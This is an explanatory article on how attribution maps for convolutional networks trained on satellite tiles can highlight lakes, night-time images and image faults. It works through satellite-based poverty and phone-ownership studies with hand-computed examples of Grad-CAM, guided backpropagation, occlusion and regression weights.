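# When attribution maps of satellite-image networks highlight lakes, clouds and image faults

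## How networks read satellite tiles and how attribution maps are made

A convolutional network is a program that turns an image into a prediction by passing it through layers of small filters. Training adjusts the values in those filters over many labelled examples until the predictions come close to the labels. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained such networks on satellite images to estimate things that are expensive to measure on the ground, such as household poverty. A trained network holds millions of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them why it made a prediction, so people use attribution maps. An attribution map scores each part of the input image by its importance for a chosen output, and software draws the scores over the image as brightness or colour.

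Some of these maps are hard to interpret. Oughton and Mathur (2020), in *Predicting cell phone adoption metrics using machine learning and satellite imagery*, trained a network to estimate phone ownership in Malawi and Ethiopia, and one of their maps highlights a lake. The highlight may well be a mistake. Households are not located on open water, so a person would call the lake an uninformative region, a part of the image with no bearing on the predicted quantity. A mistake could enter at any of several steps between the satellite picture and the highlight. The person could also be wrong, because the lake could help predict phone ownership.

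### Tiles, filters and pooling

A satellite scene is too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into tiles, small squares that the network processes one at a time. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses a standard collection called EuroSAT, which holds 27,000 tiles from the European Sentinel-2 satellite. Each tile is 64 pixels wide and each pixel covers ten metres, so a tile is 640 metres across. The tiles have 13 spectral bands, compared with the three colour channels of an ordinary photograph. Each band records a different slice of the electromagnetic spectrum, including infrared light that the eye cannot detect. This can mislead anyone who judges an attribution map by eye, because the picture under the map usually shows only red, green and blue, while the prediction may rest on a band that the picture leaves out.

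A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the tile, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. For a single band x and a filter F that is k pixels wide, the output at position (i, j) is

```
A(i,j) = Σp Σq  x(i+p−1, j+q−1) · F(p,q)      p, q = 1 … k
```

When an image has several bands, the filter has one grid for each band, and the sum includes all of them. The outputs of one filter, arranged by their position in the image, form an activation map.

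A row of four pixels, two of dark water and two of bright land, might have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 gives 0, 0.7, 0, so it responds only to the shoreline. A second filter has the weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, a constant that the network learns for each filter and adds to its outputs. This filter gives 0.8, 0.1, −0.6, so it responds to the dark surface itself. Either filter could highlight a lake, the first around the rim and the second all over.

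After the filter, a rectifier replaces every negative number with zero, so the −0.6 over land becomes 0. Many networks then apply pooling, which shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In the network described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), one round of filtering, rectifying and pooling turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 96 activation maps of 55 by 55 cells. After the fifth convolutional layer, the network has 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells. Those 9,216 numbers go into fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input. The last layer produces a score for each class, and a step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

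Early layers respond to edges and corners, later ones to textures and whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus also found a late filter that responded most strongly to photographs with little in common except grass in the background. They identified the grass by projecting the filter's responses back onto the pixels. So a network trained to name objects can also learn filters for what surrounds them.

Training a network from scratch takes far more labelled examples than a household survey can supply. The usual remedy is transfer learning. Researchers take a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, replace its last layer with one that fits the new task, and continue training on satellite tiles. In *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015) first retrained the network to predict night-time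 lights before training it to predict poverty. Satellite measurements of these lights are plentiful and can stand in for scarce data on wealth. Transfer learning can mean leaving out some bands, because common software libraries assume that a pretrained model takes three channels, as *Mission Critical* (2024) points out, and most satellite data have more.

### How a survey figure becomes a label

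The label of a satellite tile is much less closely tied to what the tile shows than the label "dog" is to a photograph of a dog.

Xie and colleagues used a survey of 2,716 households in Uganda, which its publishers had sorted into 643 groups by location. Each household counted as poor or not poor according to its spending, and each group took the label of the majority of its households. To protect privacy, the publishers gave only an average location for each group and shifted it by up to 5 km in each direction. The researchers drew a 10 by 10 km square around the shifted point and paired about 100 tiles from it, each covering one square kilometre, with the group's single label. In the worst case, the true average location is at a corner of the square, so only a quarter of the sampled area overlaps the intended area.

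Oughton and Mathur drew 20 tiles around each surveyed cluster, sorted the clusters into four bins by phone ownership, and labeled each tile with its cluster's bin. A tile that shows only water therefore has the same label as the tile that shows the village, and training reinforces the network's use of any feature in the water tile that helps predict that label.

### Five kinds of map

The activation map is the simplest map to draw because the network already computes it. It shows where one filter responded, but not whether the response counted for or against the prediction. The name causes some confusion because Oughton and Mathur, like others, use "activation maps" for maps made from gradients.

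A network can respond most strongly to one part of an image while its classification depends on another. Zeiler and Fergus showed this by sliding a grey square across photographs and recording the output at each position. In a picture of a car, the strongest activation map in a late layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the score for the correct class fell most when the square hid a wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to human faces, but the classifier depended on a dog.

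The sliding square is itself a mapping method, occlusion. It needs a baseline value, the pixel value that stands for missing content, such as grey, black or the mean colour. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, write the effect of one covered patch as

```
Δ = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)
```

where f is the network's certainty about the chosen class. Each pixel then receives the average Δ of all the patches that included it. Occlusion is easy to understand because it does something to the input and measures the result. It is slow, since every position of the patch needs its own run. It can also miss things on satellite tiles. Klotz and colleagues point out that a type of land cover often fills more of a tile than the patch can hide, so enough remains visible to keep the score up. A network could depend heavily on a large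 lake and the occlusion map could stay nearly blank.

A saliency map avoids the repeated runs by using calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the class score S near the given image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

```
S(I) ≈ w·I + b,      w = ∂S/∂I at the given image
M(i,j) = the largest |w| at pixel (i,j) over all colour channels
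```

One backward pass through the network, the same procedure used in training, computes all the derivatives at once. A large value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot, which is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Suppose the score is 5 times one pixel plus 1 times another, where the first is black water with a value of 0 and the second is a roof with a value of 0.9. The water adds nothing to the score and the roof adds 0.9, but the saliency map shows 5 for the water and 1 for the roof. The map also omits the sign of each derivative, so a pixel that would lower the score if it grew brighter looks the same as one that would raise it.

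Saliency maps tend to look like noise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got much cleaner pictures with guided backpropagation, the method behind the lake map in the phone-ownership study. It changes one rule of the backward pass. Let y be the number that went into a rectifier on the way forward, and R the gradient that arrives at it from above on the way back. The signal T that the rectifier hands down is

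```
saliency map:             T = R  if y > 0,            otherwise 0
guided backpropagation:   T = R  if y > 0 and R > 0,  otherwise 0
```

The extra condition discards every negative signal at every rectifier. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel appears in the map only if it connects to the output through at least one path on which every rectifier is active and every derivative is positive.

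Guided backpropagation does not produce a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues note, and the difference can reverse the sign of a pixel's value. If one pixel feeds two active rectifiers, each with a weight of 1, and the gradients from above are +0.5 and −0.6, the true gradient at the pixel is −0.1, so making it brighter would slightly lower the score. Guided backpropagation drops the negative gradient and gives +0.5.

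Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient only as far as the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that its activation maps respond to meaningful object parts and still keep their position in the image. For each activation map Aₖ they average the gradient of the class score y over all Z cells of the map, which gives one weight per map:

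```
αₖ = (1/Z) Σi Σj  ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i,j)
```

Then they add up the activation maps, each multiplied by its weight, and pass the sum through a rectifier:

```
L = max(0, Σk αₖ Aₖ)
```

A case small enough to do by hand has two activation maps of 2 by 2 cells. Say the class is "high phone ownership", one filter responds to roofs in the upper left of the tile, and the other responds to water in the lower right. The averaged gradients give the roof map a weight of 0.5 and the water map a weight of −1. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

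```
roofs:            0.5 × [4 0; 0 0]  =  [2 0; 0  0]
water:             −1 × [0 0; 0 2]  =  [0 0; 0 −2]
sum:                                   [2 0; 0 −2]
after rectifier:                       [2 0; 0  0]
```

The water lowered the score as much as the roofs raised it, but the finished map is blank over the water, so a reader would conclude that the lake played no part. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because leaving them in made the maps worse at locating objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, they argue, evidence against "cat" probably belongs to the dog. This reasoning is weaker for a tile whose classes are low and high values of a single quantity, because evidence against a high value is part of the explanation. The later version of *Grad-CAM* shows such evidence by flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging. The weights then become −0.5 and 1, the map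 becomes [0 0; 0 2], and the water appears as evidence against the class.

| Map | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Activation map | Where did this filter respond? |
| Occlusion | How much does the output change if this patch is replaced by the baseline value? |
| Saliency map | Where would a small change in a pixel change the score most? |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels connect to the output through an unbroken chain of positive signals? |
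| Grad-CAM | Where do the filters that favour the class, on average over the tile, respond most? |

Most viewers want to know what the prediction was based on, and none of these methods quite measures that. Occlusion probably comes closest, provided that the baseline value fairly represents the absence of whatever it replaces.

### From a coarse grid to a coloured patch

A Grad-CAM map has as many cells as the last convolutional layer, which is 14 by 14 in the widely used VGG network. The tile has 224 by 224 pixels, so software enlarges the map, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a blend of the nearest cells. This spreads colour into areas where the map was zero. For example, enlarging the map [2 0; 0 0] to 4 by 4 pixels colours nine of the 16 pixels, although the only nonzero cell covers just four. The software also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 before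 display, so a strong colour doesn't necessarily mean a strong effect.

The blurring adds to a larger uncertainty about where the evidence was in the first place. One cell of a late activation map draws on a whole window of pixels, its receptive field. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters already give a window of 7 by 7 pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) works out. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a general formula for the width r, where kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer l and a stride is the number of pixels by which a layer moves it at each step:

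```
r = 1 + Σl (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)
```

Each value in the last convolutional layer of the 16-layer VGG network can depend on pixels across a window 196 pixels wide, but on the attribution map it fills a square only 16 pixels wide. At ten metres a pixel, the square covers 160 metres of ground and the window nearly two kilometres. Near the border, the window extends up to 90 pixels beyond the tile, into padding that the network adds around the image.

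The pixels in the window have unequal influence on the output. With three layers of equal weights, the seven pixels in a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the output. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the part of the window with real influence becomes a smaller fraction of the whole as layers are added. The evidence therefore usually lies near the coloured patch, but the patch can still sit on a lake when the evidence was a road along the shore.

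### Four reasons for a highlighted lake

Suppose that the patch does lie over the water. Four explanations are open.

1. The mapping method produces the highlight, whatever the network did with the lake.
2. The network uses the lake, because lakes happen to predict the label in this dataset.
3. The lake really bears on the quantity, and the viewer was wrong to call it uninformative.
4. The tile is unlike the training data, and the network's response to it has no stable meaning.

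Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradients across the image, which can make it highlight areas the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. For example, a filter that responds equally in two corners might have the activation map [3 0; 0 3]. If the network uses only the upper-left corner, the gradients might be [2 0; 0 0], which average 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole activation map by this average and gives [1.5 0; 0 1.5], so the unused corner is as bright as the used one. HiResCAM instead multiplies the activations and gradients cell by cell, which gives [6 0; 0 0]. Draelos and Carin proved that, for networks ending in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM highlights only places that raised the score.

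Even in a full-sized trained network, Grad-CAM can highlight pixels that have no effect on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) cut the connections between the lower part of the last activation maps and the rest of a VGG-like network, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still placed the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of that strip. Guided backpropagation has a different flaw. According to Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, it largely redraws the input image whatever the class.

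When a network has learned a coincidence, the attribution map can be perfectly accurate, and the fault is in the data. Draelos and Carin cite networks that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by metal tokens in the image. The same could happen with satellite images if the few surveyed clusters beside large lakes all happened to be prosperous, since water would then predict the label. Because tiles in a cluster share a label, the network would see dozens of examples of each coincidence. Testing on randomly held-out clusters may not reveal the problem, because a held-out cluster on the same shore has the same lake and a similar label.

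The lake might also have a real effect on phone use. Fishing and lake trade could bring in cash that pays for phones, or a large lake could mean that few people live nearby, leaving little reason to build a mast. The attribution map would look the same if the link were a coincidence, because the network would do the same arithmetic. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether the link between lakes and phones holds in regions the dataset did not cover, and whether someone who knows the place can explain it.

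Networks can respond unpredictably to tiles unlike those they were trained on. Oughton and Mathur's network also responded all over a tile that the image supplier had accidentally taken at night, and training on daytime pictures does little to determine how a network handles darkness. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a network was 0.90 certain that a tile contained farmland. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the certainty rose to 0.99. The farmland still in view could explain why the certainty did not fall, but not why it rose. With most of the tile blacked out, the network still gave farmland 0.38. The black rectangle was supposed to represent "nothing here", but the network had no training examples in which black meant that. The problem is worse in bands beyond visible light. Klotz and colleagues note that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a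 thermal image. Covering a lake with black to test whether the network needs it can therefore replace one unfamiliar dark shape with another.

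## A night-light network with a filter that responds to water

One of the first networks used to map poverty from satellite images has a filter that responds to open water. Xie and colleagues published pictures of the tiles that activated it most, with maps of where on each tile it responded. The network learned its filters for another task, predicting how bright a place is at night, so the pictures don't show that lakes affected its poverty estimates for villages.

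### Learning from night-time lights

The researchers started with VGG F, an eight-layer network already trained on ImageNet. To retrain it, they had more than 330,000 daytime tiles from around survey sites in Africa, each about a kilometre wide and labelled with a night-time brightness from 0 to 63. Because 58% of the tiles had a brightness of zero, a network could have scored well by always predicting zero. To prevent this, the researchers dropped many dark tiles, repeated bright ones and grouped the brightness values into three balanced classes. That left 150,000 tiles for training and 8,000 for validation. The retrained network classified 71.7% of the validation tiles correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing.

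To find out what a filter had learned, Xie and colleagues ran the validation tiles through the network and averaged the filter's rectified activations over each tile. They then looked at the 25 tiles with the highest averages. They showed the results for four filters from the fifth layer. One responded to urban areas, one to farmland and grid patterns, and one to roads. The top tiles for the fourth showed water, plains and forests.

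These three landscapes look different to a person, but all are usually dark at night, which Xie and colleagues give as the reason the filter groups them. Training pushed the network to separate dark tiles from bright ones, but not to separate a dark lake from a dark forest. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A filter that responds to large areas without hard edges would also pick out all three, and ImageNet training could have produced such a filter before the night-light training began.

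The method also shows only twenty-five tiles, or 0.3% of the validation set, and a filter can respond less strongly to other things in the rest. Averaging over each tile favours features that fill it. A response of 1 in every cell of the activation map averages 1, while a response of 10 in one cell out of a hundred and 0 elsewhere averages 0.1, so a filter that responds moderately to water and very strongly to small jetties would look like a pure water filter.

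### From brightness to poverty

For the second task, Xie and colleagues stopped training the network and used it to turn each tile into 4,096 numbers, one from each unit in the last layer before the classifier. They averaged these numbers over the tiles around each household group in the Uganda survey, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the group's poverty label from the averages.

They compared the result with four other sets of features. One came from the same network trained only on ImageNet. Another came from the survey itself and included things that a satellite might in principle detect, such as roof material and distance to infrastructure. The table gives the accuracy and the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen poor group as more likely to be poor than a randomly chosen non-poor group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

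| Features given to the classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| Night-light network | 0.716 | 0.761 |
| ImageNet network | 0.686 | 0.690 |
| ImageNet network plus measured night lights | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| Measured night lights alone | 0.526 | 0.719 |

The AUC column in the table is a better guide than the accuracy column. The published precision and recall imply that only about 21% of the groups were poor, so a classifier that labelled every group "not poor" would have had an accuracy of about 0.79, higher than any in the table, but an AUC of 0.5.

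A year later, a follow-up study in *Science*, *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016), extended the method to five African countries and predicted amounts instead of a yes or no. Its models explained 37 to 55% of the variation in household spending between survey clusters, and 55 to 75% of the variation in household assets. This network also had a filter for water, but in the published example the filter responded only to water, not to plains and forests as well.

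Jean and colleagues expected that only "some subset" of the network's night-light features would predict economic outcomes. There is good reason to doubt that a general filter for dark terrain would belong to that subset. In the Uganda data, 51% of the groups with no measurable night light were poor, against 6% of the groups with some light, so a filter for water, plains and forests could pass on some information about poverty. But among the dark groups, a classifier relying on that filter would do little better than chance, because a poor fishing village and a prosperous one can have the same lake beside them.

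One result from a replication also suggests that night-light training lumps lakes together with forests. Head, Manguin and colleagues (2017), in *Can Human Development be Measured with Satellite Imagery?*, trained a network on night lights in Rwanda and matched the earlier result for wealth, with an R² (the share of the variation that a model explains) of 0.74. When they used the same features to predict how long households needed to reach drinking water, R² fell to 0.26. This surprised them because they had expected the features to capture nearby bodies of water. The drop would be less surprising if the features didn't separate lakes from forests, but the evidence is weak because households with piped water or a well at home counted as having no distance to travel, whether or not they lived near a lake.

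### A strong response with little effect

Even a clean water filter may have no influence on a poverty prediction. Logistic regression multiplies each unit's mean activation by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability:

```
s = b + Σk wk · mk          P(poor) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

Here mₖ is the mean activation of unit k over the group's tiles, wₖ is its weight, and b is a constant. Unit k contributes wₖ · mₖ to the sum. An activation map contains no information about the weight.

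Suppose that a village has 100 tiles, of which 40 show a lake. A water unit has an activation of 6 on each lake tile and 0 elsewhere, so its mean is 2.4. A road unit has an activation of 1 on 50 tiles, so its mean is 0.5. Let the weights be 0.01 for water and −1.2 for roads, and let b be 0.2:

```
water:   0.01 × 2.4  =   0.024
roads:   −1.2 × 0.5  =  −0.600
s        =  0.2 + 0.024 − 0.600  =  −0.376        P(poor) = 0.41

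without the water unit:   s = −0.400              P(poor) = 0.40
without the road unit:    s =  0.224              P(poor) = 0.56
```

On a map of activations, the water would be six times as bright as the roads. But removing the water unit changes the probability by less than 0.01, while removing the road unit changes it by about 0.15. If the water weight were exactly zero, the prediction would stay the same however bright the lake was.

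Most of the weights in the Uganda model were probably exactly zero. Xie and colleagues fitted it with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of every weight to the error being minimised and so drives many weights to zero. Such a fit normally has no more non-zero weights than training examples. Each round of training used about 580 groups, so some 3,500 or more of the 4,096 units would have had no effect on the prediction. Jean and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. A water unit in their model would therefore have kept some weight, but the picture of the filter doesn't show how large that weight was, or whether water counted as a sign of wealth or poverty.

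The published filters are also further from the prediction than the example suggests, because they are in the fifth layer and their responses pass through two more layers to reach the 4,096 units. One water filter may feed hundreds of units, some with positive weights and some with negative. To measure its effect, you would have to set its responses to zero, recompute the features for all 643 groups, and see how far the predictions moved. Xie and colleagues didn't report such a test. Jean and colleagues ran a different one, shuffling the daytime images among the survey sites at random and refitting the model 1,000 times. The correct images gave much better predictions than any of the shuffled sets. This is good evidence that the images carry information about poverty, but it doesn't show which filters the information came through.

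### Would ImageNet training have produced the same filter?

Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) criticised this kind of evidence in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* before experimenting on their own network. They pointed out that published work had shown a few filter responses but never analysed how these relate to predicted wealth. They also suspected that the responses "may have been pretty much the same" in a network trained only on ImageNet, with no connection to poverty.

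The training details make the suspicion reasonable. The fifth-layer filters began with their ImageNet values, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at a hundredth of the final rate in VGG's training. The filters could still have changed a lot over 345,000 rounds of adjustment, but the published pictures show them only after training. Head and colleagues froze nearly all the layers at their ImageNet values, retrained only the last convolutional block and the layers above it, and lost at most a few hundredths of R². ImageNet also contains many landscapes, and the grass filter that Zeiler and Fergus found came from a network trained only on photographs.

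However, the night-light network did improve on ImageNet features. Accuracy rose only from 0.686 to 0.716, about 19 more correct answers out of 643, but AUC rose from 0.690 to 0.761, which closes most of the gap to the survey features. Added brightness information alone doesn't explain the gain, because ImageNet features combined with the measured lights reached an AUC of only 0.700. Night-light training must have changed what the network extracted from the daytime tiles.

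But Xie and colleagues measured the gain on the last-layer units, while the suspicion concerns the fifth-layer filters shown in the pictures. They had reset the layers in between to random values and retrained them on night lights. A water filter could have stayed almost as ImageNet training left it while the later layers learned a new use for it. So the gain doesn't resolve Sarmadi and colleagues' suspicion. Comparing the filter's responses to the same tiles before and after night-light training would, and the experiment would be easy to run.

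The gain also failed to carry over to Santiago, Chile. Piaggesi, Gauvin and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting City Poverty Using Satellite Imagery*, used VGG F to estimate household income there, once with ImageNet training only and once after night-light training on African tiles. The ImageNet version did better in all ten comparisons. For small districts across the whole metropolitan area, its R² was 0.484, against 0.356 for the night-light version. This doesn't undo the Uganda result, because African villages and a large South American city are very different, but it suggests that the night-light features were specific to the region where the network learned them.

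Several of the same researchers later dropped the intermediate task of predicting night lights. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained networks directly on the wealth of about 20,000 African villages. Their best models beat the night-light method even when trained on only 5% of the surveyed villages. Their network, too, has filters for water bodies, along with others for urban areas, farmland and deserts. Water filters appear with both night-light and wealth labels, so finding one reveals little about what a network was trained to predict.

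### Poverty models in 2026

The night-light method is now mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use night-time images as direct inputs. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained their model on three million pairs of satellite images without night-light labels, then adapted it to survey data. The model is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. A single model for Africa explained 63% of the variation in wealth, and the method beat convolutional baselines in Malawi and Mozambique.

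Reported accuracy has risen less than the change in methods might suggest. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.75 and cites values from 0.56 to 0.76 in eight recent papers, close to the range that Jean and colleagues reported for assets in 2016. The newer tests are often harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Pettersson and colleagues also found that, on a wealth index from 0 to 100, an individual estimate typically needed an interval 28.7 points wide to contain the true value 90% of the time. Around an average neighbourhood, an interval that wide covers both homes with basic floors and few durable goods and homes with televisions and refrigerators.

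*Poverty Mapping*, a review by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists interpretability among the field's persistent challenges. Zheng and colleagues support their model with coloured maps of the three main patterns of variation in its internal features. Towns, roads and fields stand out in these maps. As with the water filter, the maps don't show how much the patterns affect the prediction. A final linear layer converts the features into a wealth estimate, and it can give little weight to a pattern that varies strongly across an image.

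Researchers still interpret units by looking at the images that activate them most. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) did this for networks that turn a location's coordinates into a list of numbers for use in other models. One unit responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, a mixture much like water, plains and forests. To rely less on a few top images, they also compared many pairs of places that activate each unit and scored the unit by how alike the places look. Some of the ten highest-scoring units responded to faults in satellite images from around Greenland.

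## A lake and a night-time tile in a model of phone ownership

Oughton and Mathur published maps of three tiles with their phone-ownership study, and the highlighted areas include a lake and an image fault. The maps trace the network's output back to the pixels, so they are more closely related to the network's prediction than pictures of the tiles that activate a single filter. But they don't map the final estimates of phone ownership, because the network only sorts tiles into four bins and the estimates come from a regression that Oughton and Mathur fitted afterwards.

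Oughton and Mathur posted the study as a preprint in June 2020, last revised it in June 2021, and also published it in the journal Telematics and Informatics. Phone companies are reluctant to build masts where they can't tell how many people would pay for a connection. Areas without coverage have no call records to estimate this from, but satellites do photograph them.

### From a household survey to an estimate

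The labels came from World Bank surveys of 12,447 households in 780 clusters in Malawi and 4,954 households in 530 clusters in Ethiopia. For each cluster, Oughton and Mathur calculated the percentage of households with at least one phone and the monthly spending per person on phone services. They drew a 10 by 10 km box around the cluster, sampled 20 locations inside it, and downloaded a tile for each from Planet, which operates a large fleet of small imaging satellites. This gave them 26,200 tiles, 15,600 for Malawi and 10,600 for Ethiopia.

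For each quantity, they divided the clusters into four bins of equal size and labelled each tile with its cluster's bin. They used a version of the VGG network with eight convolutional and three fully connected layers, pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it directly on the four bins, without the night-light step that Xie and colleagues used.

Sorting into bins can separate villages that are nearly the same. If a boundary lies at 50% ownership, villages with 49% and 51% get different labels. For clusters in the top or bottom tenth of a bin, Oughton and Mathur therefore used a mixed loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce:

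```
L = α · CE(o, l) + (1 − α) · CE(o, n)
```

Here o is the network's output, l is the cluster's own bin, n is the bin just across the boundary, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the named bin a high probability. If the network predicts the neighbouring bin for such a tile, the penalty is smaller than under the ordinary loss.

After training, they ran each tile through the network and kept 4,096 numbers from the second-to-last layer. They averaged these over the 20 tiles of each cluster and used ridge regression to predict the actual percentage or amount from the averages. They fitted five regressions on different parts of the training data and averaged their predictions.

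### How well the model worked

For the tests within a country, Oughton and Mathur held out 30% of the clusters at random. Guessing among four equal bins would be right 25% of the time. In Malawi, the network chose the right bin for 44% of held-out tiles when predicting ownership and 41% when predicting spending. In Ethiopia, both figures were 38%. When they trained the network in one country and tested it in the other, accuracy fell to 29–31%.

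The regression results are better because each cluster estimate draws on 20 tiles. The table gives the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a model that always predicts the mean and negative for a worse one. The two baselines are ridge regressions, one on population density and the other on night-time lights.

| Model | Ownership, Malawi | Ownership, Ethiopia | Spending, Malawi | Spending, Ethiopia |
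|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Night-time lights | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Network trained in the same country | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Network trained in the other country | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In Malawi, the network explained about twice as much of the variance in ownership as either baseline, but for spending its gain over population density was only 0.04. So the images contain information about phones beyond what population and night lights provide, but how much depends on the country and the quantity being predicted.

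The last row is relevant to the lake because a real link between landscape and phone ownership should carry over to other places better than a coincidence in the survey data would. Most of the network's accuracy did not carry over. That could mean it had learned many coincidences, but real links can also differ between countries. For example, phone ownership might be high near a lake with a busy fishing trade in Malawi but not near a salt lake in Ethiopia. The test also covers the whole model and gives no separate result for lakes.

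The tests within a country are easier than they may seem because, as Oughton and Mathur acknowledge, a village held out at random can have a close neighbour in the training set. Holding out whole areas in turn, as well as random groups, would have raised the number of training runs to 40, which they considered too many. They did keep nearby clusters together when they fitted the regressions, but the network had already trained on all of those clusters.

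### The three maps

On two of the three tiles, the maps highlight the roads. On one of these, the map also highlights a lake in the top left corner. The third tile is a night-time image that the supplier provided by mistake, and its highlights are much more widespread. Oughton and Mathur describe the highlights as falling in "meaningless parts of the image".

They did not generalise from this to the whole dataset of more than 20,000 images, because somebody has to inspect each map individually. They also warned that the model could show "unpredictable, unexpected, and unexplainable behavior" when put to use. The warning is reasonable, though three maps are little evidence either way. The maps show that such highlights exist, but not how often they occur or whether they change any estimate.

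Mathur had the same difficulty in a related project, the code repository *predicting poverty replication*, which repeats the method of Jean and colleagues in Malawi, Ethiopia and Nigeria with a VGG network trained on night-time lights. The network's maps tend to highlight roads and the edges of bodies of water, but Mathur notes that there were far too many images to check by hand. The repository also includes a map of one faulty image, with dim highlights near the border.

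A network can highlight water without any training on phone data, so the lake highlight is less likely to reflect something special about phones. However, night lights and phone ownership are related, and the two networks could have learned the same thing from different labels. The maps of the two faulty images also differed. One had widespread highlights, and the other had faint ones near the border, so a person could not rely on a single typical pattern to recognise a bad tile from its map.

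### What the maps measure

The pictures that Oughton and Mathur call activation maps come from guided backpropagation. They say they passed a tile through the network, ran backpropagation from the tile's known class, stored the gradient at each pixel, removed the negative values, and plotted the rest in shades of grey.

This description leaves out the removal of negative signals at every rectifier. That step defines the method in both the original paper and Captum, a software library of attribution methods. Removing negative values only at the end, at the pixels, produces an ordinary saliency map that keeps just the positive gradients.

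The two procedures can give opposite results for the same pixel. In the earlier example with gradients of +0.5 and −0.6, removing negative values only at the pixels would leave the pixel black, while guided backpropagation makes it bright.

Mathur's other repository credits existing visualisation code, so the phone study probably also used the standard method and described it loosely. If it did, a bright lake in the map doesn't establish that the true gradient there was positive.

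The choice of class causes a larger problem. Each map explains the score for the tile's true bin, even if the network chose a different one. With accuracy between 38% and 44%, the network put most held-out tiles in the wrong bin. For those tiles, the map shows which pixels would raise the score of a bin that the network did not choose. Oughton and Mathur don't report the true bin or the chosen bin for any of the three tiles, so a reader can't tell whether the lake supported a high estimate or a low one, or had little to do with the network's choice.

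They justify using gradients on the grounds that a larger derivative "can be thought of as a larger contribution". For dark water, even the sign can be wrong. Say that an average pixel has a value of 0.4, a lake pixel has a value of 0.1, and the derivative at the lake pixel is +2. If the score is roughly linear over that range, then compared with an average pixel the lake pixel changes the score by

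```
2 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.6
```

The map would show the pixel as bright because its derivative is large and positive, yet its darkness lowers the score.

Rescaling before display could also matter, particularly for the night-time tile. On a daytime tile, the gradients might be 0.2 along a road and 0.002 elsewhere, so everything but the road looks black. On a dark tile, they might range from 0.001 to 0.002 throughout. If each map were scaled to its own maximum, the dark tile would appear highlighted all over, even though its gradients were no larger than those in the black parts of the daytime map. Oughton and Mathur don't give the scale, so the widespread highlights might reflect strong gradients or weak ones brightened by rescaling.

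The maps show which pixels affect the score for a bin, while the ownership estimate comes from the regression. The score and the regression use the same 4,096 numbers but weight them differently, so the lake could affect the choice of bin and hardly affect the estimate. Someone could map the estimate itself by computing the gradient of the regression's output with respect to the pixels, which would take no more work than the published maps.

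### How a night-time image gets into the data

A cloud filter can let unusable images through. Planet's method for estimating cloud cover marks a pixel as cloudy if it is significantly brighter than expected for that place and time of year, according to the company's product specification (Planet, 2018). A night-time image has no such pixels, so it counts as completely clear and would pass a search that accepts at most 5% cloud, or even one that accepts none.

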